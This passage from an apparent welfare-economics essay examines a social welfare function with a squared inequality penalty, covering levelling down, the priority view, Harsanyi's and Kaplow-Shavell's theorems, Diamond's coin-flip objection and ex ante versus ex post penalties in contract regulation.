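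The leaky-bucket formula gives the same limit when k, the fraction of each unit that reaches the recipient, is zero. A planner beyond this limit would keep taking from party 1 even if the recipient got nothing.

If any part of a transfer arrives, the planner prefers transferring utility to destroying it, and the final gap is below the limit. The problem in its pure form arises only when the planner can lower one party's utility but cannot raise the other's. A transfer that loses almost everything along the way comes close, though. If β = 0.1 and only 1% of a transfer arrives (k = 0.01), a planner who starts from (10, 2) takes 3.07 units from party 1 to give party 2 about 0.03.

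The labor contract with fixed pay is a more realistic case. With R = 2, θ = 0.8, pay of 0.6 and no externality, the best level of benefits reaches 0.8, the worker's preferred level, at β = 3.125. The gap there is 0.16, which is exactly 1/(2β). At any higher β, the planner requires more benefits than the worker wants:

| | q = 0.80 | q = 0.864, the optimum at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.760 | 0.654 |
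| Worker | 0.600 | 0.596 |
| Gap | 0.160 | 0.058 |
| W at β = 10 | 1.104 | 1.216 |

Both parties are worse off at the optimum, but the firm loses about 26 times as much as the worker, so the gap between them closes. In effect, the regulator makes the worker take unwanted coverage because it costs the firm money. The limits on benefits that appear above β = 2 in Hitzig and Niswonger's model of firm control arise for the same reason.

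### Levelling down

Philosophers call this kind of change levelling down. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) uses it to challenge the principle, accepted by many egalitarians, that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. If the principle is true, removing inequality is always an improvement in one way, however it happens. Parfit imagines a natural disaster in which the better-off lose all their extra resources and nobody benefits. Another example is blinding everyone who can see, with no benefit to people who are already blind. Many people find it absurd or monstrous to say that either event would be good in any way.

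The objection is that levelling down achieves nothing good. This is a stronger claim than that levelling down would be wrong, which egalitarians can agree with because nearly all of them care about other things besides equality. The stronger claim applies to W at every positive β. Even at β = 0.01, where the limit is a gap of 50, a move from (10, 2) to (7, 2) cuts the penalty from 0.64 to 0.25, which partly offsets the loss of surplus.

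The usual reply is that a pluralist, who values both equality and well-being, can say that levelling down is better in one respect and worse overall. Subramanian argues in *Equality, Priority, and Distributional Judgements* (2021) that levelling down is a difficulty only for people who care about nothing but equality. W is a pluralist function, since it includes total surplus as well as the penalty.

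The reply protects W only when the gap is below 1/(2β). Parfit distinguishes Moderate Egalitarians, who think that when levelling down helps no one, the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality, from Strong Egalitarians, who think that the gain sometimes outweighs the loss. Below the limit, a planner who uses W agrees with the Moderates. For example, at β = 0.01, moving from (10, 2) to (7, 2) lowers W from 11.36 to 8.75. Above the limit, W ranks the levelled outcome higher all things considered, so the planner is a Strong Egalitarian and can no longer say that levelling down is better in only one respect.

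Parfit's illustration of the Moderate view is hard to reproduce with W. A Moderate thinks that a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 is better than one with everyone at 100, but may think that a world with half at 70 and half at 200 is worse. If each half counts as one party, W ranks (70, 200) below (100, 100) only if

270 − 16,900β < 200

which requires β above about 0.0041. But the limit is then a gap of less than 121, and the gap in (70, 200) is 130. A planner who shares the Moderate's judgment about (70, 200) must therefore also favor taking something from the better-off half and giving it to no one. The squared penalty has this effect whenever a planner who starts from equality rejects a change that gives one party more than three times what it costs the other.

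Parfit later argued, in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), that even a consistent Moderate is open to objection, because a moral theory has to be right about which facts make outcomes better or worse, as well as about which outcomes are better overall. A theory that implies universal blindness would be in some way good may be wrong about which facts matter, even if it never implies that anyone should be blinded. Still, Parfit did not think the objection was decisive, because it is not absurd to claim that equal misfortune is better in one way.

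A regulator may reasonably worry more about the overall ranking, because it determines policy. Parfit's point matters when the regulator has to justify choosing a positive β.

### Must a worse outcome be worse for someone?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces much of the objection's appeal to a premise called "the Slogan". The premise is that no situation is better or worse than another in any respect unless somebody is better or worse off in it in some way. If the Slogan is true, (7, 2) is not better than (10, 2) in any respect, because nobody gains.

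Temkin thinks the Slogan is false and offers two kinds of counterexample. In the first, a generation lives for today, and the next generation has poorer lives than it would have had under a more careful policy. If the choice of policy also affects which children are born, these children are not worse off, because they would not have existed under the careful policy. The policy of living for today still seems worse in at least one respect. The second kind involves desert. Suppose sinners fare better in one outcome than in another, and saints fare equally well in both. Someone who thinks people should fare as they deserve may find the first outcome worse, although it is worse for no one.

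Without the Slogan, Temkin sees little reason to deny that undeserved inequality is unfair and that unfairness is bad. Temkin accepts the consequence that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but does not favor blinding anyone, because equality matters only to some extent and other things matter too.

This reply defends a positive equity weight, but not the rankings W gives above its limit. One of Temkin's own examples compares a world with some people at 2,000 and others at 1,000 to a world with some at 20 and others at 10. Many people believe the first is better overall, even though its gap is a hundred times as wide. With one person at each level and β = 0.003, the first world scores 3,000 − 3,000 = 0 and the second scores 29.7. W therefore ranks a change in which everyone loses 99% of what they had as an improvement.

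Parfit denies that the levelling-down objection needs the Slogan. He accepts that outcomes might be better in ways that benefit no one, for instance when people keep their promises or wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. Someone can accept this and still deny that a misfortune that leaves everyone equally badly off is better in any way. Temkin replies that such a denial, however heartfelt, is not an argument.

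They disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Temkin's counterexamples remove one general reason for dismissing the value of equality, but they don't show that equality has value. Temkin bases that claim on the judgment that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A reader who doesn't share that judgment about the blind can give up the Slogan and still reject the principle of equality.

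Temkin also mentions a fallback for egalitarians, which the philosopher Andrew Williams suggested calling conditional egalitarianism. On this view, equality is valuable in itself in some circumstances but not in others, such as when everyone is blind. A planner who held this view would need an equity weight that varies with how well off the parties are.

### Equality or priority

Parfit's own suggestion was that many people who think they value equality actually value something else. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture given in 1991, starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. They can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit represents the choice with these numbers:

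| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the first would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. W favors the city if β is above 4/156, or about 0.026. At that weight, levelling down raises W only when the gap exceeds 19.5, so W can favor the city without also favoring levelling down.

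Parfit asks whether helping the second child would be less urgent if that child had no better-off sibling. If not, the urgency comes from how badly off the child is, not from the gap between the siblings. This is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them.

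Under W, the value of an extra unit for the second child depends on how much the sibling has. At β = 0.03, the unit is worth 1.6 if the sibling has 20, but only 1 if the sibling also has 10. A prioritarian would give the unit the same value in both cases. A prioritarian would also see nothing in favor of levelling down, because it benefits nobody.

Temkin, drawing on an argument by Ingmar Persson, replies that prioritarians have no special claim to the idea that only effects on people matter. Prioritarians think that a benefit of a given size improves the outcome more if it goes to someone worse off, even though that person gains no more from it than anyone else would. The value of an outcome then depends on more than how much people gain. Adler, by contrast, argues in *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology* (2024) that a ranking can depend entirely on the size and moral weight of each person's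 gains and losses and still respect Pareto improvements. Such a ranking can plausibly also count transfers that narrow the gap between a better-off person and a worse-off one as improvements. If that is right, concern for the badly off can be based entirely on effects on people.

Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by saying that equality matters because of how people ought to treat each other, not because unequal outcomes are bad. Parfit calls this the deontic view. Some versions apply only to goods that people produce together and give equal shares only to those who contributed. These versions fit a regulator of contracts well, because W's penalty also covers only the two parties. Under a deontic view, a worker can have a claim to be raised to the firm's level but no claim that the firm be brought down. W can't represent that difference, since it scores outcomes without regard to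 how they came about.

The other way is to object to inequality's effects. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) says that inequality can mark people as inferior, let some dominate others, weaken self-respect, encourage servility and damage relations between members of a society. O'Neill finds it hard to see why inequality would be bad apart from these effects. If an employer's loss of power makes a worker less servile, and that is good for the worker, the change is not levelling down. The planner should then record a rise in the worker's utility, so that the employer's and worker's utilities go from, say, (10, 2) to (7, 3). Adding a penalty for the same harm would count it twice.

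### The theorem of Kaplow and Shavell

A well-known theorem also connects fairness with violations of the Pareto principle, but W has a different problem. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) consider planners who give weight to something other than people's utilities, such as a planner who wants punishments to fit crimes whether or not this makes anyone better off.

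To prove this, suppose two legal systems each give two people a utility of 5, but punishments fit crimes only under system A. The planner adds a bonus of 1 for that, so A scores 11 and B scores 10. If each person under B then gets enough extra money to raise their utility to 5.1, B's score rises only to 10.2. The planner still chooses A, even though both people are better off under B.

The general proof assumes that everyone wants more of some good, such as money. It also assumes continuity, meaning that a slight change in the amount of that good can't abruptly change the planner's ranking. If a planner ranks A above B when everyone's utility is the same in both, a small enough increase in the good will leave that ranking unchanged.

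The continuity condition is open to question, and the law professor Howard Chang challenged it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2000. A planner could rank systems by total utility and use the fit between punishment and crime only to break ties. This planner cares about more than utility but never overrides a unanimous preference, because any difference in total utility decides the ranking. Woo (2018) also calls the condition problematic, but rebuilds the theorem on a weaker one that prevents a planner's method from magnifying small errors. That might matter because a tiny mistake in measuring utility could reverse the tie-breaking planner's ranking.

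In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the result for a single society with one set of utility functions. But they point out that social choice theorists usually take "welfarism" to require also that a planner rank utilities in the same way whatever people's utility functions are. For example, a planner could consider only utilities within each society, but use β = 0.01 in one and β = 0.02 in another because their histories differ. This would violate the requirement, but not the Pareto principle as long as utility gaps in both societies stay below 25.

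In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with this but called it irrelevant to their purpose. They had in mind principles, such as fitting punishments to crimes or rewards to merit, that require a single society to consider more than utilities. Such a principle would not be satisfied if every society considered only utilities, even if the weights differed between societies. After this exchange, the theorem still applies to such principles but implies less about fairness in general.

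The theorem does not apply to W, which depends only on u1, u2 and u_r and so gives the same score to any two outcomes with the same utilities. The theorem shows that a planner who considers anything besides utilities will violate the Pareto principle. A planner who considers only utilities can still violate it, and W does because its score can fall when someone's utility rises.

The theorem would apply to W if the planner made β depend on how a gap arose. Suppose β is 0.05 if party 1 got ahead by deceit and zero if by luck. Then (10, 2) scores 12 if it results from luck, while (10.5, 2.5) scores 9.8 if it results from deceit. The planner ranks the second outcome lower, although both parties are better off in it and the gap of 8 is below the limit of 10.

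### Ways to repair the function

A planner might keep W but veto any outcome if an available alternative would help someone and hurt no one. The veto works for a single decision, but it can produce a cycle over a series of decisions. At β = 0.1, (7, 2) beats (3, 3) by 6.5 to 6, and (3, 3) beats (10, 2) by 6 to 5.6, but the veto requires the planner to choose (10, 2) over (7, 2). A planner who wants a consistent ranking has to change the formula.

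The smallest change is a cap on β. If no gap can exceed 8, then any β up to 1/16 keeps W below its limit. But the possibility of one extreme gap weakens the penalty everywhere. If some contract could produce a gap of 100, β can't exceed 1/200, and at that value (10, 2) beats (5, 5) by 11.68 to 10. With a new cap for each decision, adding an option with a huge gap, even one nobody would choose, could reverse the ranking of two other options.

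Under the absolute-gap penalty, S − b|D| with b at most 1, levelling down is never an improvement, however large the gap is. The penalty can also reproduce Parfit's Moderate view. With b between 0.54 and 1, (100, 100) ranks below (100, 200) but above (70, 200). But the planner's concern can no longer grow more than in proportion to the gap. At b = 1, the rule is the worst-off rule, so (10, 2) and (7, 2) tie.

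A third formula keeps the square but applies it to both terms:

S² − kD²

Here k is a new weight between 0 and 1. If neither party's utility is negative, the gap can't exceed total surplus, so a gain to either party never lowers the score. The unit of utility no longer matters, because doubling every utility multiplies every score by 4, but the zero point now does. At k = 1, (5, 5) scores higher than (10, 2), 100 to 80, but adding 8 to every utility makes the unequal outcome score higher, 720 to 676. The formula also doesn't work for someone like Angela, whose utility was −7 when measured from her new fallback.

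Under the priority view, the planner adds up a concave function of each person's utility and has to choose how concave to make it. With square roots, (10, 2) ranks above (5, 5), by 4.58 to 4.47, whereas with logarithms (5, 5) ranks higher, by 3.22 to 3.00. Any increasing function ranks (10, 2) above (7, 2), but the planner has to give up the idea that the gap matters in itself.

For two people with positive utilities, the sum of logarithms gives the same ranking as S² − D², because both rank outcomes by the product u1 × u2. A planner's choices between two-person outcomes therefore may not reveal whether the planner cares about equality or priority.

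The last repair comes from finance, where investors often score a portfolio by its average return minus a multiple of the variance. That rule has the same flaw as W, since an extra gain in a good year can lower the score. The monotone mean-variance rule fixes this by giving each portfolio the best score an investor could reach by throwing away some of the return. Applied to W at β = 0.1, it gives (10, 2) a score of 6.5, because the planner could discard 3 units and reach (7, 2). Scores below the limit stay the same. Above it, further gains to the better-off party don't change the score, so the planner has no reason to cause or prevent a loss of those gains.

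| Rule | (10, 2) | (7, 2) | (5, 5) | What the planner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W at β = 0.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 10 | Respect for Pareto improvements |
| W with β capped at 1/16 | 8 | 7.44 | 10 | A strong penalty on small gaps if large ones are possible |
| S − b\|D\| at b = 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 10 | A concern that grows faster than the gap |
| S² − kD² at k = 1 | 80 | 56 | 100 | Negative utilities and a free choice of zero point |
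| Sum of logarithms | 3.00 | 2.64 | 3.22 | The idea that the gap itself matters |
| Monotone mean-variance at β = 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10 | Any value for gains above the limit |

The repairs also differ in how they treat people whom a choice does not affect. Suppose the planner chooses between (10, 2) and (5, 5) for two people, and a third person's utility is the same either way. The next table shows each rule's scores, extended to three people, when the third person has 1 and when they have 10. The capped and monotone rules share the first row because all four outcomes are below the limit.

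| Rule for three people | Third person has 1 | Third person has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean − 2β × variance, β = 0.03 | 3.36 against 3.45 | 6.48 against 6.33 |
| Sum − 0.3 × the gaps between all pairs | 7.6 against 8.6 | 17.2 against 17.0 |
| Sum of the products of all pairs | 32 against 35 | 140 against 125 |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.00 against 3.22 | 5.30 against 5.52 |

Under the first three rules, the planner picks the equal split if the third person has 1 and the unequal split if the third person has 10. Under the sum of logarithms, the choice does not depend on how much the third person has.

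Someone who objects to inequality itself may welcome the reversal. If the third person has 10, the equal split leaves two people behind the third, whereas the unequal split leaves only one person behind the other two. A planner who prefers to ignore people unaffected by a choice has to add up a separate term for each person, as the priority view does.

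## Equal chances or equal outcomes when results are uncertain

When results depend on chance, a planner can penalize the utility gap in two ways. An ex ante penalty compares the parties' expected utilities, the probability-weighted averages of what each might get. An ex post penalty compares what the parties end up with, so the planner scores each possible result and averages the scores.

Suppose a planner with β = 0.04 can either flip a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) or give both parties 4 for certain.

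| | Coin flip | Sure (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |
| W with an ex ante penalty | 10 | 8 |
| W with an ex post penalty | 6 | 8 |

Both parties prefer the flip, because each expects 5 instead of 4. The ex ante planner agrees with them. The ex post planner overrules them, because one party will end up 10 ahead however the coin lands. That gap is below the limit of 1/(2β), which is 12.5, so this planner would not want to destroy utility once the coin has landed, and levelling down does not explain the disagreement.

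The average of a squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the gap's variance. It follows that

ex post score = ex ante score − β × variance of D

In the example the gap is either 10 or −10, so its variance is 100 and the ex post score is 4 lower.

Other rules that favor the worse-off face the same choice. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare a coin flip between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with one between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Each person expects a utility of 45 from the first flip and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But a planner who adds up the square roots of realized utilities gets 12 from the first and 13 from the second, and so prefers the second. So the priority view can also conflict with what everyone wants if the planner applies it to results instead of prospects.

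### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed that a planner who wants to avoid such conflicts, and to be consistent about risk, has to give up the penalty altogether. The theorem comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
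- The planner's preferences satisfy them too.
- The planner respects the Pareto principle for lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it.

The most important expected utility axiom is independence. Someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer a 30% chance of p to a 30% chance of q, if the other 70% is the same in both. People who satisfy all the axioms rank lotteries by the average of some utility function, weighted by probability.

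From these assumptions it follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b

Here the weights are positive and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

A planner who follows expected utility, treats two people alike, and is indifferent whenever both of them are cannot penalize gaps between their utilities. Suppose a coin flip gives them utilities of either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each person's expected utility is 5, the same as from a sure (5, 5), so both people are indifferent between the flip and the sure outcome, and the planner must be too. The planner values the flip at the average of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are equal because the planner treats the two people alike. All three outcomes must therefore have the same value, but any penalty on the gap would make (5, 5) more valuable than the other two.

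If the penalty applies to gaps in realized utility (ex post), W satisfies the expected utility axioms but violates the Pareto principle for lotteries. If it applies to gaps in expected utility (ex ante), W respects that principle as long as the gaps stay below 1/(2β), but violates the independence axiom.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal weights. Amartya Sen also objected that the weights could change whenever people's utility functions did. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this by considering every possible set of utility functions. If the planner's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those options, the same weights must apply to every set. They are equal only if we also assume that the planner treats everyone alike.

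Sen also questions what the utilities measure. Suppose someone prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In that person's utility function, the first $500 adds more than the second. Mongin and Pivato point out that this only restates the choice. The first $500 may do more for the person's life, or the person may simply dislike risk.

If well-being differs from the utility that explains choices between lotteries, the theorem allows a planner to add up a curved function of each person's well-being, which would permit the Kolm-Pollak rules, for example. It still wouldn't permit W, because no rescaling turns S − βD² into a sum with a separate term for each person.

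### Diamond's objection

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that social preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and two people have equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person, which results in utilities of (1, 0), or flip a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the government considers those two outcomes equally good, independence requires it to be indifferent between flipping the coin and giving the good to the first person. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

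With an ex ante penalty, W ranks the coin flip above the outright gift, as Diamond does, because the coin flip scores 1 and the gift scores 1 − β. With an ex post penalty, both score 1 − β, so Diamond's objection also applies to planners who care about equality but look only at results.

A judge drew on the same intuition in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Epstein and Segal quote the judge, who held that the victims should have been chosen by lottery. One of the judge's reasons was that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. Another was that it guards against partiality, a reason that even a planner who only adds up utilities could accept.

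Equal chances can lead to results that an egalitarian would find hard to accept. Mongin and Pivato retell an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, a choice between a sure (3, 1) and a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4). With an ex ante penalty, the flip scores 4 and the sure outcome scores 4 − 4β, so the flip is better at every positive β. With an ex post penalty, the flip scores only 4 − 16β, so the sure outcome is better. Anyone who worries about people ending up with nothing has a reason to side with the ex post planner. Adler and Sanchirico observe that such a planner would typically spend more than an ex ante planner on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, where everyone faces a small risk and a few people suffer terribly.

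Ex ante judgments are also less convincing when people disagree about the odds. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, two people consider a bet in which the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 10. Each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 8. An ex ante planner who accepts both estimates gives the bet a score of 16, which is 6 more than the total surplus will be, whoever wins.

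The planner could use a single set of probabilities for both people, but might then have to reject a deal that both of them want. Under mild conditions, no planner who satisfies the expected utility axioms can respect every unanimous preference when two people differ in both their beliefs and their utility functions.

### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, defended the plain sum against Diamond and Sen, arguing in part that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Harsanyi (1978) went further and argued that these standards are inescapable for policy decisions. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because Diamond's example tests whether rationality requires a society to satisfy independence.

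Another reply was that a planner who values chance doesn't need to flip coins, because nature has already distributed talents, health and much else at random. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would think it fairer to reshuffle everyone's genes at random than to leave them as they are. According to Mongin and Pivato, Simon Grant and co-authors offered a way to resist this argument in 2010. They distinguish a lottery over who someone will be from a lottery over what will happen to them, so a planner need not apply the same axioms to both.

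The last reply is that a penalty on utility gaps counts the poorer person's greater need twice. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wealth. If one person has 100 and the other has nothing, their utilities add up to 10, but if each has 50, the sum is about 14.1. A planner who adds up utilities therefore already favors the equal split, because wealth does more for people who have little of it. If the planner also penalizes the gap in utility, or takes a curved function of each person's utility, the poorer person's need counts again. On this view, utility has no diminishing returns of its own, because a unit of utility is by definition worth the same to everyone.

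This is a good objection to a planner whose only reason for the penalty is that poor people need money more. It is less effective against someone who thinks a gap is unfair even after fully counting everyone's needs. The objection also assumes that the square root measures need. If the square root measures only how much people dislike risk, it describes their attitudes to their own gambles, which don't determine how much it matters that one person is worse off than another.

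The objection does not apply in Hitzig and Niswonger's contract model. Utility there is quasilinear, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth exactly $50 to either party, and only the penalty accounts for need or inequality.

In practice, a regulator has to be clear about what β stands for. Suppose people are risk-averse and get utility −e^(−kx) from x dollars. Adding up these utilities gives a Kolm-Pollak rule, which W approximates at small gaps when k = 4β. A β of 0.05 could therefore reflect either risk aversion with k = 0.2 or a concern for fairness. If the regulator later replaces dollars with these utilities, only the part of β that reflects fairness should remain.

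### A quadratic rule for fair chances

Epstein and Segal respond to Diamond by dropping Harsanyi's independence assumption for society, while keeping expected utility for individuals and the Pareto principle for lotteries. They replace independence with the two axioms described earlier, which apply when society ranks two lotteries equally. Under these axioms, reversing the odds in a mixture of the two lotteries leaves its social ranking unchanged, and an even mixture is better than either lottery if people disagree about which is better.

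Together, these axioms imply that a fair coin is best. With an ex ante penalty and β = 0.04, a fair coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 10. A coin that favors one party two to one scores 9.56, and a coin that always favors the same party scores 6.

The quadratic functions that Epstein and Segal derive from these conditions increase with each person's expected utility. They also give the midpoint between two equally good points a higher value than either point. Any quadratic function with both properties satisfies all the conditions.

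With γ = 0 and an ex ante penalty, W belongs to this family if no possible gap reaches 1/(2β). To check the midpoint property, take two equally good outcomes with gaps D_a and D_b, counted as negative when party 2 is ahead. A fair coin flip between them raises W by

β(D_a − D_b)²/4

The increase is positive unless the two outcomes have equal gaps, in which case their total surplus must also be equal and the outcomes are the same. In the coin-flip example, the increase is 0.04 × 400/4 = 4, which raises the score from 6 to 10.

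If the penalty applies to utility gaps after the uncertainty is resolved (ex post), W doesn't belong to the family. A fair coin flip between two equally good outcomes then scores the same as either outcome.

Epstein and Segal's main example is a function that, for two people, gives the same ranking as S² − kD², one of the repairs to W in the previous section. The function belongs to their family however large the gap is, as long as all utilities are positive.

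### Why the planner stops flipping

Critics of Diamond's view say that it would lead society to flip coins forever. Suppose party 1 wins the first flip. The planner can now accept (10, 0), which scores 6, or flip again for a score of 10. If the planner ignores the first flip, a second flip looks as attractive as the first did.

Epstein and Segal reply that the planner should evaluate the whole plan, including the chance that party 2 had and lost. A plan to flip once gives expected utilities of (5, 5) and scores 10. A plan to flip a second time if party 1 wins the first flip gives party 1 a one-in-four chance of winning, so expected utilities are (2.5, 7.5) and the score is 9. The first plan scores higher, and a planner who sticks to it accepts the first result.

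This means that the planner's ranking changes once the coin has landed. If party 1 wins, the planner in this example should rank the remaining options by

S − (β/2)(D − 10)²

The penalty is now zero when party 1 is 10 ahead. A planner who began by wanting equality would therefore defend a gap of 10 because party 1 won it fairly.

In another example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, the first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The planner ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to flip a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which leaves the winner with a utility of 12 and the loser with 2.

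Under the original rule, the planner would give the loser both units of money after the flip, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Under the updated rule, the planner keeps to the plan and gives the loser only one. Epstein and Segal defend this as respect for a fair process, and add that a planner who kept revising such decisions would lose credibility. But someone who cares about how people end up could reasonably think the loser still has a claim to the extra money.

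Epstein and Segal use the same reasoning to answer Harsanyi's point about nature. Once nature has assigned genes at random, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, so a second lottery would make things worse. They argue that the plain sum of utilities has the stranger implications. If organ transplants were free and safe, a planner who adds up utilities would be indifferent about whether to force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with a patient.

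They acknowledge that their theory does not determine the date from which the planner should assess people's prospects. If the planner starts before birth, and everyone had the same prospects then, the ex ante penalty is zero for every inequality that follows. If the planner starts today, earlier lotteries don't matter. Whether the planner objects to inequality can therefore depend on a starting point chosen outside the theory.

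### Random choice without comparing utilities

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) also recommends randomizing in Diamond's example, but it combines people's choices instead of their utilities. In its model, each person picks each option with some probability, and the planner has to respect any agreement about these probabilities. For instance, if everyone picks A more often than B, the planner must do the same.

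They prove that the planner's choice probabilities must then be a weighted average of everyone else's. This is equivalent to random dictatorship, in which the planner draws one person at random and does what that person would choose. With equal weights, each person in Diamond's example has an even chance of getting the good.

Unlike with W, the planner doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's, but may not choose a good compromise. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9). If each party almost always picks the option that gives them 10, the planner in effect flips a coin, and each party expects about 5. Both would rather have a sure 9. W picks (9, 9) with either kind of penalty, since it scores 18. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey suggest that people could also take turns as dictator, but in this example each party would still average only 5.

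### Default contracts under an ex ante penalty

In Hitzig and Niswonger's main application, the regulator penalizes the gap in each contract after the parties have bargained, so the penalty is ex post. The average penalty has two parts, one for the average gap and one for how much the gap varies between workers:

β × (average gap)² + β × variance of the gap

An ex ante penalty, applied before anyone knows how much coverage a worker wants (θ), would include only the first part. The regulator could eliminate that part by adjusting default pay, so default benefits would have no equity role.

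For example, suppose the worker and the firm have equal bargaining power. The table compares two defaults, each with pay set so that the average gap is zero. A negative lead means the worker is ahead.

| | Default benefits of 0 | Default benefits of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default pay | R/2 + 1/6 | R/2 − 1/12 |
| Firm's lead at θ = 0 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Firm's lead at θ = 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Ex ante penalty | 0 | 0 |
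| Ex post penalty | 16β/180 | β/180 |

The parties bargain to the same level of benefits under both defaults, so average surplus is also the same. An ex ante regulator is therefore indifferent between the two defaults, even though workers who want the most coverage end up much further behind the firm under the first default.

Limits on benefits would also no longer serve equity, so only concern for outsiders would justify them. When the firm controls bargaining and γ = 0.2, the best minimum would stay at 0.10 instead of rising with β. Hitzig and Niswonger's conclusion that greater concern for equity calls for higher minimum benefits therefore depends on the penalty being ex post.

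The ex post penalty is easier to defend here, because θ is uncertain for the regulator but not for the worker. Someone with a chronic illness may have known for years that they need a lot of coverage. An average gap of zero doesn't help them if it is zero only because other workers have higher utility than their employers. An ex ante penalty would make more sense if each worker's θ changed over a career, so that the same person sometimes had higher utility than their employer and sometimes lower.

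A regulator could also combine the two approaches by giving the variance of the gap a weight λ between 0 and 1:

average S − β × [(average gap)² + λ × variance of the gap]

At λ = 0 the penalty is ex ante, applying to gaps in expected utility, and at λ = 1 it is ex post, applying to gaps in realized utility. A planner prefers Diamond's coin flip to the outright gift whenever λ is below 1. Any λ above 0 makes the planner count gaps in realized utility, but it also means the planner can overrule a unanimous preference. For example, at β = 0.04, the flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 10 − 4λ, so a planner with λ = 0.1 would choose a guaranteed (4.9, 4.9) even though both parties prefer the flip.

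In the contract model with equal bargaining power, any λ above zero, however small, restores the equity role of default benefits. Default pay removes the average gap, so the regulator uses default benefits to reduce the variance, and their best level is 1/2 for all such λ.

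## How large the equity weight should be

A regulator of contracts could set β at zero and still serve a society that cares a great deal about inequality, because governments can also reduce inequality through taxes and benefits. If these do so with a smaller loss of total surplus, contract law should ignore the utility gap. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give the standard argument for this division of labor in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*.

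### The case for zero

Suppose high earners pay 30% of each extra dollar in income tax, and lawmakers want to move another 1% of their income to the poor. They could adopt an inefficient legal rule, such as one that makes rich people pay extra damages for accidents they cause. High earners would then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, after paying 30 cents in tax and 1 cent in damages. Lawmakers could instead keep the efficient rule and raise the tax to 31%. High earners would still keep 69 cents, so they would have the same reason to work. But the inefficient rule would also make rich people too cautious and poor people too careless, while the higher tax would not.

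In Kaplow and Shavell's main example, accidents under the efficient rule cost each person $1,000 a year, counting precautions, harm suffered and damages paid, minus damages received. Under a redistributive rule, the cost rises steadily from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone with $100,000. The original tax takes 20% of any income above $10,000 and pays people below that level 20% of the shortfall.

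| Income | Original tax | Accident costs, redistributive rule | New tax | Accident costs, efficient rule | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $1,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

People at every income pay the same total in both cases, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the new tax raises an average of $250 more per person, which is the amount the redistributive rule wasted. The government can give that money back and make everyone better off.

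The same reasoning applies to the labor contract with pay fixed at 0.6. A planner with β = 1 raises benefits from 0.40 to 0.68, which costs the firm 0.30 and gives the worker 0.15. If a tax could take the same 0.30 from the firm's owners and give the worker 0.15, about half the money would be left over. On this view, the regulator should use β = 0, and society should address inequality through the tax schedule.

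Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, add that an income tax reaches everyone and depends directly on income, whereas many legal rules affect only the few people who end up in a dispute. Some plaintiffs are also richer than the people they sue. In contracts, prices tend to adjust to offset a rule's effect. If the law requires coverage that is worth $50 a week to a worker and costs the firm $50, the firm can cut pay by $50, leaving both as well off as before.

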